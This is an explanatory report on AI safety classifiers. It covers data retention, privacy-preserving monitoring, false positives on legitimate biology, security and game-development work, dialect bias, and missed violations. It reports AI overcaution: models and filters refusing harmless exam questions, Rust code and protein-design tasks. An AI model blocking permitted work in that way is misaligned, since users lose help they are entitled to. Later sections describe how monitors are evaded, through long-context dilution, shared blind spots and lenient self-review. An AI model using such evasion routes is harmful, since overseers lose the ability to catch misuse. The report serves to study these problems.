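Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trains its models on business data unless the customer agrees. OpenAI has applied this rule to its API since March 2023. Consumers who use Claude can opt out of having their conversations used for training, except for flagged conversations. The version of Anthropic's privacy policy that ConductAtlas stored in May 2026 allowed the company to still use these to improve its detection of harmful content, enforce its policies or advance safety research. Another version mentions training models for the trust and safety team.

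This exception is reasonable because real attempts at misuse are rare, and a classifier trained without them would have to rely on artificial examples. Mistaken flags are also useful for training, because they identify harmless requests that the classifier misclassifies as harmful. But the exception also means that a classifier's error can override a user's choice to opt out.

### What zero data retention leaves in place

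Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let another company store their clients' information. Under *zero data retention* (ZDR), the developer does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering. Developers offer ZDR to approved business customers, but not to people with consumer accounts.

Under zero data retention (ZDR), classifiers still check each request live and can block an answer. But the developer can't go back to the text later, so it can't connect requests made on different days or have a reviewer read them.

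The name is also slightly misleading, because both companies make exceptions. If OpenAI's scan of an uploaded image suggests child sexual abuse material, the company keeps the image for manual review. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists flagged content and legal holds as exceptions. Some OpenAI features, such as saved conversations, don't qualify for ZDR and can store data until the customer deletes it. OpenAI may also keep encrypted intermediate computations for up to 24 hours to avoid processing the same long prompt twice.

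In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering ZDR by default on its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It calls these *Covered Models*. Their prompts and answers are stored for 30 days, even when customers use the models through another company's cloud service. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform, the stored data stays with the cloud provider. Customers could keep ZDR by staying on older Claude models.

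Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which Anthropic predicted that data retention would be "unpopular" and could threaten its commercial success, especially if competitors didn't follow. The company still considered retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span several requests.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, published on 19 August 2026, instead announced a system meant to detect patterns across requests while keeping ZDR. Two weeks later, Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with ZDR for their own internal applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* adds that the company can withdraw this temporary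 option, for example after misuse.

The temporary option leaves a gap in the monitoring that Anthropic had called essential. The gap may be fairly small, since an outside attacker is unlikely to work through a bank's internal tools. But Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen business credentials, and a thief using a bank's account would also benefit from the bank's privacy arrangement.

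OpenAI's commitment to ZDR also has limits. In its API documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for ZDR for particular customers, after written notice. Under one option, it then stores the customer's text in encrypted form and doesn't let staff read it unless the law requires them to. Under another, called Safety Retention, it can store flagged text and have people review it if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. The two companies' positions are closer than their announcements suggest, because Anthropic has added exceptions to its original policy of retention for everyone and OpenAI can withdraw ZDR.

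### Monitoring text that the developer's staff can't read

Suppose someone steals a law firm employee's login and uses the firm's OpenAI account to plan a break-in at another company, a few harmless-looking requests at a time. In the zero data retention (ZDR) version of OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, the text of those requests stays in storage that the law firm controls. OpenAI's automated system examines related requests together and detects the pattern. The firm gets a full alert and can look up the requests and the employee's login. OpenAI's staff learn only the alert's category and severity, such as "cybersecurity, high".

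That may be enough for OpenAI to act against the account. If the firm thinks the alert is a mistake, it can show OpenAI the relevant text. OpenAI has also been developing a version in which it stores the text, encrypted with keys only the customer holds.

Anthropic's design is similar. Its automated systems analyse a rolling window of recent traffic, which the customer can store in its own cloud account and encrypt with its own keys. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the cloud provider charges for storage. Customers can choose their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review separately, so a company could use its own keys but still let Anthropic's staff review flags.

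Both designs make the customer responsible for much of the investigation. Gogia thinks ZDR moves this burden rather than removing it. A large bank already has a security team trained and legally cleared to read sensitive records, and that team may understand employees' work far better than an outside reviewer. But a ten-person company may have nobody to read the alerts.

The arrangement works worst when the customer is the attacker. A front company set up to develop malware would ignore the alerts, or use them to learn which requests to avoid. OpenAI would still receive the category and severity, and could close the account without seeing the text. Developers also approve customers for these arrangements individually, which should exclude many front companies. Approval wouldn't stop a dishonest employee at a legitimate company.

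Developers can store text in encrypted form, but an ordinary classifier can't read it until it is decrypted. Customers then have to trust that the software running at that moment does only what the developer promised. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk about OpenAI's work in this area, discusses two technologies that could reduce the need for that trust.

*Confidential computing* runs a program in a protected part of a processor that encrypts its memory, so even the machine's operators can't see what the program is reading. With *remote attestation*, the processor signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. A customer can compare this with the fingerprint of an audited version and release the decryption keys only if they match.

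A matching fingerprint shows which program is running, but someone still has to check that the program is safe. Limiting the program's output makes this check easier. If an alert can have one of 20 categories and one of five severity levels, there are 100 possible alerts, so each one can carry less than seven bits of information. Even a badly designed classifier couldn't fit a client's name into one alert, although it could in principle encode one across many.

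Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because developers retrain classifiers to keep up with new attacks, and every new version has a new fingerprint. Customers that audit each version may be running outdated defences, while those that accept every version automatically get little from attestation.

OpenAI tested Private Safety Processing with early customers in August 2026, and its API documentation now lists it as an option for customers that provide their own storage. Anthropic planned to introduce its system in phases from autumn 2026. Tetali describes the wider field as an "open area of exploration".

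### Studying conversations in groups

Anthropic also wants to know how people use Claude in general, which doesn't require identifying anyone. It built Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, for this purpose. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) explains how the system turns individual conversations into descriptions of large groups.

Suppose a nurse writes, "I work nights at the clinic in a village of 100 people. How do I ask Dr Harris for day shifts?" A small Claude model reads the conversation and answers a fixed question about it, such as what the user wants done. The researchers instruct the model to leave out private details, so it might write "get advice on asking an employer for different shifts". They call each answer a *facet*.

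Clio then converts each facet into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. A standard method called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups. It looks for a chosen number of central points $c_1, \dots, c_k$ that make this total as small as possible:

$$\sum_i \min_j \lVert e_i - c_j \rVert^2$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of conversation $i$, and the formula adds up each embedding's squared distance from its nearest central point. The nurse's request would probably be near requests about pay rises and parental leave. A larger model reads samples from the group and writes a short summary and a title, perhaps "Advice on negotiating working conditions".

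Clio protects privacy at four points. The model omits private details from the facets, and Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts. The model that writes the group summaries has instructions to leave out private information, and another model checks every summary and removes any that still include it. Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly, including details that could identify a 15-person business or the nurse's village.

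They tested these protections on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. An automated auditor rated text from 1 (identifies a person or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody), and they counted text rated 1 or 2 as containing private information. About 10% of the original conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the facets. All of the group summaries scored above 3.

These results suggest that the first steps remove most private details, but the exact figures are uncertain. On a separate test set, the auditor was wrong about 2% of the time, which is more than the 1.5% it reported for the facets. The test examples were deliberately hard, so it may do better on ordinary text. The certainty of the result for group summaries depends more on the number of summaries than on the number of conversations. With 100 conversations per group, a size the researchers use in a cost estimate,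 5,000 conversations would produce only 50 summaries. Finding no leaks in 50 summaries is consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 6%.

Small counts can reveal information even when the summaries don't. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of a group of 100 conversations sorted by the user's level of frustration. If the published results show 70% "low" and 29% "medium", readers can work out that the remaining conversation was "high", even though Clio hid that category because it was too small. Anthropic treats this as a privacy harm only if it helps someone learn about an identifiable person or organisation.

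The appendix accompanied a pilot in which Anthropic let three outside research teams study about 250,000 conversations each. The teams chose the questions but received only summaries and counts for groups of conversations. Anthropic's staff first read every summary and redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of them in each study. They did this partly to hide descriptions of how users got around safeguards, so these figures don't measure how often private information leaked into the summaries.

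Anthropic also gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the published data. They identified nobody, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's summary repeated distinctive phrases. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially. The audit is useful evidence about that release, but it assumed an outsider working from published material. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) report that a deliberate attack on a local copy of Clio recovered the medical history in up to 65% of artificial patient chats, and they argue that the audit doesn't rule out such an attack. The two sides disagree mainly about how determined an attacker Clio should withstand.

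When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, staff turn off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and can trace results back to accounts. Only a small number of authorised employees can see these results.

With those protections removed, Clio can find schemes that summaries of single accounts miss, such as the forty fake gardeners with separate Claude accounts. In a real case, it found a large group of requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic, sent from many accounts. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed them. Tamkin and colleagues say Anthropic doesn't automatically ban anyone because of a Clio group. The measured privacy results apply only to the research version of Clio.

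### A mathematical limit on what a summary can reveal

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions, and nobody can prove that they always will. *Differential privacy* offers a guarantee instead. In its simplest form, a method $M$ has this property if, for any two sets of conversations $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one conversation, and any set of possible results $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

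With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, including the nurse's conversation could make any published result at most about 1.1 times as likely as it would be without the conversation. A reader of the result could therefore learn very little about whether the conversation was included or what it contained. Methods usually achieve this by adding random noise to counts.

Tamkin and colleagues considered differential privacy guarantees difficult to apply to Clio because it produces detailed text. *Urania* (2025), a research design, gets around this by publishing only keywords that several conversations share. According to *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026), Urania groups conversations privately, adds noise to the group sizes, selects keywords under the same guarantee and has a model write each summary from the keywords alone. The model isn't given the conversations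 at that stage, so it can't repeat a private detail from them. The summaries are presumably less detailed as a result.

Urania's guarantee applies to each conversation separately, so it is weaker for a person who has several. If the nurse had 20 conversations about the same problem, the limit would rise from 1.1 to $e^{20 \times 0.1}$, or about 7.4. Protecting everything a user has written would require more noise or less detailed results.

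Differential privacy can't replace account monitoring. It ensures that no single conversation has much effect on the result, but a system that looks for someone planning an attack has to produce a different result when such a person is using the service. Differential privacy therefore suits research on how people use a service, and perhaps public statistics about misuse, but not enforcement.

### Courts can change how long data lasts

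Every retention period described above has an exception for legal obligations. In the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, a court ordered OpenAI to keep all its output logs, including conversations that users had deleted, according to *OpenAI Retention And Safety Pressures* (2026), a summary of news coverage. OpenAI objected that keeping logs indefinitely created privacy and security risks.

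An order like this requires a company to preserve data, not to hand it over. But a conversation about a divorce that a user had deleted would still exist, so a hacker could steal it, or a later order could require OpenAI to produce it. That user had no part in the dispute and may never have asked ChatGPT about a news article.

Courts and government agencies can also demand conversations stored for safety monitoring. If a developer keeps conversations for 30 days to look for cyberattacks, a court or agency can demand them in that time for an unrelated purpose. If the developer keeps flagged conversations for two years, it has a collection of the messages most likely to interest an investigator. Shorter storage periods reduce how much a court or agency can obtain with any one demand, but they don't help once a court has ordered the developer to stop deleting.

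ZDR gives stronger protection because, apart from the exceptions, there is no stored text to preserve. If the customer stores the text, a court can still demand it from the customer, but the customer knows about the demand and can contest it with its own lawyers. If OpenAI stores text under keys that only the customer holds, OpenAI can hand over only unreadable data. OpenAI's other encrypted option rules out human review "unless required by applicable law", so an order might still force OpenAI to let someone read the text.

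### Is automated scanning surveillance?

A common defence of automated monitoring is that people read almost none of the conversations. In the earlier example, human reviewers would see 1,355 of 100 million exchanges, or about one in 74,000. A human reviewer might recognise a neighbour or gossip about what they read, which a classifier can't do, and the classifier may keep nothing after computing a score. The model has to process the user's words anyway to answer them, so a probe that scores the same computation reveals little more to anyone.

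Critics can reply that monitoring affects people even if no employee reads their messages. An automated flag can cut off an answer, extend storage from 30 days to two years or start a process that ends with a ban or a police visit. Police referrals may already keep some people from mentioning violent thoughts, and wider scanning could discourage questions about a drug problem or an extremist relative, even if no employee would have read them.

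The comparison with human reading also makes scanning look better than it should, because without automated tools nearly all these conversations would go unread. At three minutes per exchange, reading all 100 million in a day would take 625,000 reviewers, which no company would hire. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that Clio could process 100,000 conversations for $48.81, so 100 million would cost about $49,000. Since the realistic alternative to machine scanning is usually no scanning, the case for it has to rest mainly on the harm it prevents. That case is strong for a narrow classifier that checks conversations for help with biological weapons and discards its scores, but weaker for a broad one that stores a record of every rude message.

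A developer can also easily change what a scanning system looks for. A new paragraph in a prompted classifier's policy could describe malware or criticism of a government. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that tools like Clio could threaten civil liberties. Anthropic's precautions include strict access controls, limits on storage and a decision not to support analysis by location. These are sensible, but the company sets them and could change them under pressure from a government or a new owner.

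Outside checks would make such changes harder to hide. An auditor could compare the policy in a running classifier with the published one, and remote attestation could show that the company hadn't replaced it after the audit. Developers have so far designed their strongest privacy protections for business customers. A person who asks a consumer chatbot about an illness still has to trust the company's description of what it looks for and what it keeps.

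## Legitimate use that gets flagged

Classifiers make many of their mistakes on ordinary questions about health and biology. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test by an unnamed author, gave 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5 before the August update to its biology safeguards. The safeguards blocked 43 of the questions. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answered all 120.

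| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes, and another about how muscles recover after very intense exercise. With only 15 questions per subject, luck could explain why high-school biology did worse than virology, but not why both did so much worse than philosophy. The computer security result is harder to interpret, because Fable 5 refused nearly all of Vals AI's computer security questions. The cybersecurity classifier may respond mainly to practical tasks rather than to the textbook knowledge that exam questions test.

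### Work that looks like misuse

Some false alarms occur because a harmless request contains words that sound dangerous. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports that some models treated a request for code using "unsafe" types in Rust as a security risk, although "unsafe" is a standard technical term in that programming language. Others refused to write a study plan for synthetic biology. In these cases the models themselves refused, but a classifier can make the same mistake. Training it on more examples of harmless uses should help.

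Other harmless requests resemble harmful ones in substance. Anthropic points out that scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own network, may run the same commands as a criminal. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* notes that many of a would-be weapon maker's questions could just as easily come from a genuine researcher. No monitor, however accurate, can tell identical requests apart without knowing who sent them.

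Activation probes seem to have more trouble with this kind of work than text classifiers do. Cunningham and colleagues found this for harmless science questions but gave no figure. On 750 harmless security requests, Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 5.7%, while three language models used as text classifiers flagged between 2.3% and 3.3%. The probe caught only slightly more of the harmful requests in the same test. At a stricter setting, the probe flagged 2% of the harmless requests and the text classifiers flagged at most 0.3%, but the probe's lead in catching harmful requests was larger.

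A second classifier can correct some of these mistakes, but in Anthropic's production system a strong enough false alarm from the probe can still outweigh the second classifier's result.

Fiction is hard to classify partly because attackers use it to hide harmful requests. Google's researchers tested such attacks, and a classifier trained to catch them may also flag a novelist's scene in which a character poisons a dinner guest. People who study extremism or abuse may be flagged because they often have to quote the material they study. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) report that a small open safety classifier flagged about 65% of test statements that quoted or mentioned hate speech in order to oppose it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published comparable figures for fiction or for research on extremism.

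### What a low average hides

The average refusal rate on Anthropic's live traffic fell from 0.38% with its first published classifiers to 0.05% with the production system that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Because these are averages, some groups of users may not have benefited.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that virologists send one in every 1,000 requests.

| Group | Share of traffic | Refused by old system | Refused by new system |
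|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 0.1% | 20% | 30% |
| Everyone else | 99.9% | 0.36% | 0.02% |
| All users | 100% | 0.38% | 0.05% |

Refusals could rise by 50% for virologists even as the average falls by 87%, and the published averages can't rule this out. A developer could check by measuring the false positive rate separately for each profession or subject, using harmless requests that people in that field have written or reviewed.

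Even a moderate rate of false flags can make a model useless for work with many steps. If an agent designing a protein makes 20 requests and each has a 5% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is 64%, assuming the mistakes are independent. A chat user can rephrase a blocked question, but an automated run may stop. In the exam test, Fable 5's blocks appeared in Claude Code as errors, which could halt a larger job that depended on the answer.

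### Complaints about Claude in 2026

In early April, people who used Claude Code to analyse software vulnerabilities found that it had begun to block tasks it had accepted days before. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Tim Becker tried to resume several exploit development sessions and got the same error each time. Once the classifier had flagged something in a conversation, even a simple follow-up could fail, and the user had to restart the session.

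More complaints followed the release of Claude Opus 4.7. SC Media reports more than 30 complaints on GitHub that month about blocks on apparently harmless content, including structural biology, security teaching material and prompts in Russian. *Claude Opus 4.7 has turned into an overzealous query cop, devs complain* puts the earlier rate at two to seven complaints a month. In *Claude opus 4.7*, a post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, one developer described blocks on requests to change a single value from true to false.

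A reply in another thread on that forum, *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, offers a plausible explanation. According to the reply, Opus 4.7 has stricter cyber safeguards than its predecessor, and the filter examines the whole chat and the user's code as well as the latest message. A harmless edit could therefore fail because of a file the user had forgotten about. A notice that identified the file, or at least placed the problem in earlier material, would save the user from repeatedly rewording an innocent request. That detail would also help an attacker find the trigger, so an AI developer might give it only to verified users.

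Thirty complaints are weak evidence about a service with so many users, since one angry post can prompt others. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *RefusalBench*. They wrote three versions of each of 47 protein-design tasks. In one task, the versions differ mainly in whether the designed protein must attach to a human protein, a tuberculosis protein or a bacterial toxin. They sent all 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

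A model's score for distinguishing the versions is its refusal rate on the most dangerous targets minus its refusal rate on the harmless ones. A model that refuses 90% of the dangerous versions and 20% of the harmless ones scores 0.70. Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions of the model and was no better at detecting the dangerous targets. The most likely cause of the lower score is that it refused many more of the harmless ones.

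Anthropic's classifiers probably account for many of these refusals. When the researchers changed the instructions given before each prompt, the refusal rates of the two Claude models tested moved by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of three other companies' models moved by 27 to 87 points. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals also gave the same kind of reason. This pattern is more likely to come from a separate filter than from a model judging each case.

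The benchmark can't establish the right refusal rate. A protein that attaches to a toxin might be the start of an antidote, so even some refusals of the dangerous versions may be mistakes. All four Claude models and xAI's Grok 4.20 refused a separate set of 15 openly harmful prompts every time. Grok was also the best of the 19 models at distinguishing dangerous targets from harmless ones, so it seems possible to refuse openly harmful requests without blocking so much ordinary biology. But the prompts included no jailbreaks, and Anthropic is strict partly because skilled attackers disguise dangerous work as research.

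Biologists ran into blocks on Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had expected. In its launch post, Anthropic described the safeguards as "stricter than would be ideal", and in August it explained that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback on the rewritten rules, which now contain detailed exceptions for harmless uses. Users should now have far fewer problems with questions about symptoms or lab results. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology and drug development.

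When Anthropic apologised to AI researchers for Fable 5's hidden safeguard, it also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers (Fortune, 2026).

### When the rule itself is the problem

Around the start of November 2026, game developers complained that Claude Code would no longer help them recreate existing games, even when a client had commissioned the work. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a description of the restriction as "a blanket category rule against 'games'" and reports that developers found no exemption. Anthropic confirmed that the limits were deliberate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning*.

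If Anthropic intended the rule to cover commissioned work, the classifier applied it correctly, and better training wouldn't help these developers. They would need Anthropic to add an exception and a way to prove that the game's owner had hired them. Fable 5's blocks on virology are similar, because Anthropic chose to reroute questions on the subject even though most people who ask them mean no harm.

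People can also lose access for reasons unrelated to what they typed. HLTH (2026) reports that US export controls temporarily cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in mid-2026, after Amazon researchers described ways around Fable 5's safeguards. Bans over unpaid bills or unsupported regions may be just as unfair to a user, but they shouldn't count as classifier errors.

### Access for verified professionals

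Anthropic's main remedy for professionals whose legitimate requests get flagged is to find out who they are. Suppose one in 50 requests for a working exploit comes from a criminal, but only one in 5,000 when the sender has passed a background check. Even if the requests are identical, the developer has good reason to answer senders who have passed the check and hesitate over those who haven't.

Anyone can use Anthropic's ordinary models to review code for security problems or find vulnerabilities in their own source code, but classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or tests of whether an exploit works. People whose jobs include these tasks can apply for looser safeguards through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Since October 2026, the program has offered three levels of access, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Anthropic aims to reply to applications within seven business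 days.

Some legitimate professionals won't qualify. Independent researchers can get only Defense access, and they need a paid plan, so a freelance penetration tester can't get Red Team access as an individual. Anthropic may turn down an organisation if it can't confirm what the organisation does, and is more cautious about those that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. It reviews applicants for Specialized access together with the US government.

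Approval doesn't remove every block either. Anthropic prohibits denial-of-service attacks, extortion and mass destruction of data at all levels, and warns that approved users may still run into refusals and classifier blocks on permitted work. Some complaints about Opus 4.7 came from security users whose approval apparently didn't carry over to the API.

Users in the programme give up some privacy and convenience. Anthropic normally has to store their data to look for misuse, although organisations with a suitable exemption can keep zero data retention. Because a stolen account with loose safeguards would be valuable to a criminal, Defense users have until 15 December 2026 to adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys. Until then, their keys expire every seven days.

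Biologists have had to wait longer. In August, Anthropic announced that the first participants had joined a programme for life scientists, also developed with the US government, while other biology and chemistry researchers remained limited to Opus models. In its September launch post for Fable 5.1, Anthropic promised wider enrolment soon, but the matching Mythos model was then open only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic was working with the government to extend access to other countries. A more precise classifier would have helped a vaccine researcher in Kenya sooner than an access programme.

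### Languages, dialects and identity terms

Classifiers can also treat people differently because of how they write. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) compared the scores that toxic-bert, a widely used open model, gave to text in African American English and Standard American English. On average, the African American English text scored 1.8 times as high for toxicity and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate".

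The ratio between two groups' average scores doesn't show how much more often one group is flagged, because that also depends on the threshold. If the groups averaged 0.05 and 0.09, a threshold of 0.5 might flag hardly anyone in either group, while a threshold of 0.07 could flag far more of one group than the other. Ghimire makes a related point, that the bias causes harm when somebody sets a seemingly neutral threshold and acts on the scores.

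Part of the bias comes from the people who label training data. Sabadin and colleagues describe earlier research in which labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its author probably wrote in African American English. A classifier can also inherit bias from the language model it is built on. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises evidence that the filters used to clean training text remove a disproportionate amount of African American writing, which leaves models with fewer ordinary examples of it.

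Sabadin and colleagues compared languages using test sentences that native-speaking experts had written or checked in eleven languages. Some were harmless but resembled hate speech, such as "We fought hard for queer rights." Others expressed hate without slurs or swearing. The table gives results in five of the languages for two open safety classifiers, the larger Qwen3Guard model and PolyGuard.

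| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 63.9% | 2.9% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both classifiers often failed to recognise hate in Hindi and flagged less of everything in that language, so a report that gave only false positives would make Hindi speakers look the best treated. *BabelSafe* (2026), another multilingual test, avoids this problem by highlighting a low false positive rate only when the classifier also catches at least half of the unsafe items.

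False positive rates differed fairly little between the other languages. Apart from Hindi, Qwen3Guard's rates ranged from 23% to 31%, and with samples of this size, chance alone could produce a gap of about seven points between the best and worst of ten languages. The differences in missed hate are much too large to be explained by chance. PolyGuard wrongly flagged harmless text most often in Arabic, where it also missed more hate than in any other language except Hindi.

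These rates are much higher than ordinary users would experience, because the researchers chose sentences that are easy to confuse with hate speech. They also tested the classifiers on a task other than the intended one, which is judging requests to a chatbot. But native speakers judging the same sentences did reliably better than the classifiers in nearly every language, so the difficulty of the sentences doesn't fully explain the errors. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds systems to detect online harm.

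Some errors may come from the training data. If most examples in Cyrillic or Arabic script are harmful, a classifier can learn to treat the script as a warning sign. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses multilingual training data designed to remove this shortcut. One way to do this is to include harmless and harmful examples in similar proportions in each script, so that the script no longer helps predict the label. This might help with complaints like the one about Russian prompts, although nobody has shown that the script caused those blocks.

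The same approach works for subjects. Cunningham and colleagues suggest generating artificial requests close to the line between allowed and forbidden. For a biology classifier, these might be pairs of requests about the same pathogen, one about how a hospital should store samples safely and the other about how to make the pathogen spread more easily. Since the pathogen's name appears in both, the classifier would have to learn to tell them apart by purpose.

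### Automated appeals at Meta

Social media is a comparable case in which software also handles appeals. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely more on AI to decide which Facebook and Instagram accounts break its rules and to judge appeals. It later laid off thousands of staff, including people who did that work.

*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes users who lost their accounts, drawing on reporting by The New York Times. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta accused her of fraud and deception, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she couldn't request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator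 and wrote to Meta employees, but got the accounts back only after the newspaper intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

Meta replied that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It added that its older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, these cases are poor evidence of how accurately the new AI bans people.

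Fewer mistaken bans could still leave more people permanently locked out if fewer of those bans are reversed on appeal. Suppose human staff wrongly ban 1,000 accounts and human reviewers restore 700 on appeal, leaving 300 banned. With 13% fewer mistakes, AI would wrongly ban 870, but if automated appeals restored only 200 of those, 670 would remain banned. An automated appeal may well do worse than a human one if it uses a similar model and the same evidence, because it will tend to repeat the original mistake. In Rodney's case, someone had to find out who controlled the account at the time, and a second scan of its contents couldn't have shown that.

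## Violations that go undetected

Users can complain when a classifier blocks them by mistake, but a missed violation may leave no sign that anything went wrong, because the user got the harmful answer they wanted. Some users deliberately disguise what they are doing, and no published safeguard stops all of them, but many other violations are missed for more ordinary reasons.

### When the classifier shares the model's blind spots

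Developers often build a classifier from a model related to the one it monitors, so both may lack the same knowledge. If a new synthetic opioid gets a nickname after both models finish training, the main model might explain how to divide it into doses for sale, and the classifier might let the answer through, because neither recognises the name.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more mistakes in common. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend, so better models alone may not solve the problem.

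A developer could use a checker from another company's family of models, but this seems to help less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of open models judge whether claims were true. If the two models wrongly accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the false claims, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their mistakes, the share that both accept is

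$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two models that each accept 20% of false claims would both accept 4% of them if their mistakes were independent. With a correlation of 0.36, the average for probes on models from the same family, they would both accept 9.8%. Pairing probes on models from different families lowered the average correlation to 0.26, at which both would accept 8.2%. Halving one model's error rate while the correlation stayed at 0.36 would lower the shared errors to 6.3%. In the study itself, using different families cut shared mistakes by about one percentage point with one kind of probe and slightly increased them with another.

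A developer would therefore probably gain more from a more accurate second classifier than from an equally accurate one made by a competitor. Anthropic's finding that a probe and a text classifier make usefully different mistakes is consistent with this, because Gorbett and colleagues paired probes only with probes and text judgements only with text judgements. They also tested factual claims, not policy violations.

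A model can also be too lenient when it judges its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate code they had just written. When the code appeared in a new conversation, the ratings separated working code from faulty code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. When a model rated the code in the same reply that contained it, the AUROC fell to 0.89. In another test, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction. Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect.

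Most classifiers should avoid this bias because they judge the conversation from outside. Anthropic's self-assessment method, in which Claude judges a conversation right after answering, is closer to the format that produced the bias, so it may miss some answers that a fresh copy of Claude would flag. Models don't always favour text from their own family. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a judge from the same family as the model that wrote the text scored 0.605 on one test, and a judge from another family scored 0.615.

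### Long conversations and agent sessions

A harmful passage is harder to detect when harmless text surrounds it. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, placed short harmful samples in Wikipedia text and tested 15 safety classifiers. On average, the classifiers caught 76% of the samples in 256-word texts but only 25% in 32,768-word texts. The rate for OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model fell much less, from 84% to 69%.

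Length caused only part of the decline. When the researchers filled the long text with copies of the harmful sample, the average fell only from 85% to 68%. The surrounding text seems to have made a single sample harder for the classifiers to detect. The artificial texts may exaggerate this effect, but the decline was similar when the researchers used real chatbot conversations as filler.

Google's results suggest that a more capable classifier can detect very long attacks as reliably as short ones. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of very long ones, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9% and 6%.

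A developer can also split a long conversation into chunks and check each one. Chen and colleagues found that this raised the average F1 of six classifiers from 65% to 82% on their main test. But every chunk is another chance for a false flag. A harmless conversation of 32,768 words, split into 256-word chunks, gets 128 checks. If each check had a 0.05% false positive rate and the mistakes were independent, the conversation would have about a 6% chance of at least one false flag. Separate checks can also miss harm that becomes clear only when two distant passages are read together.

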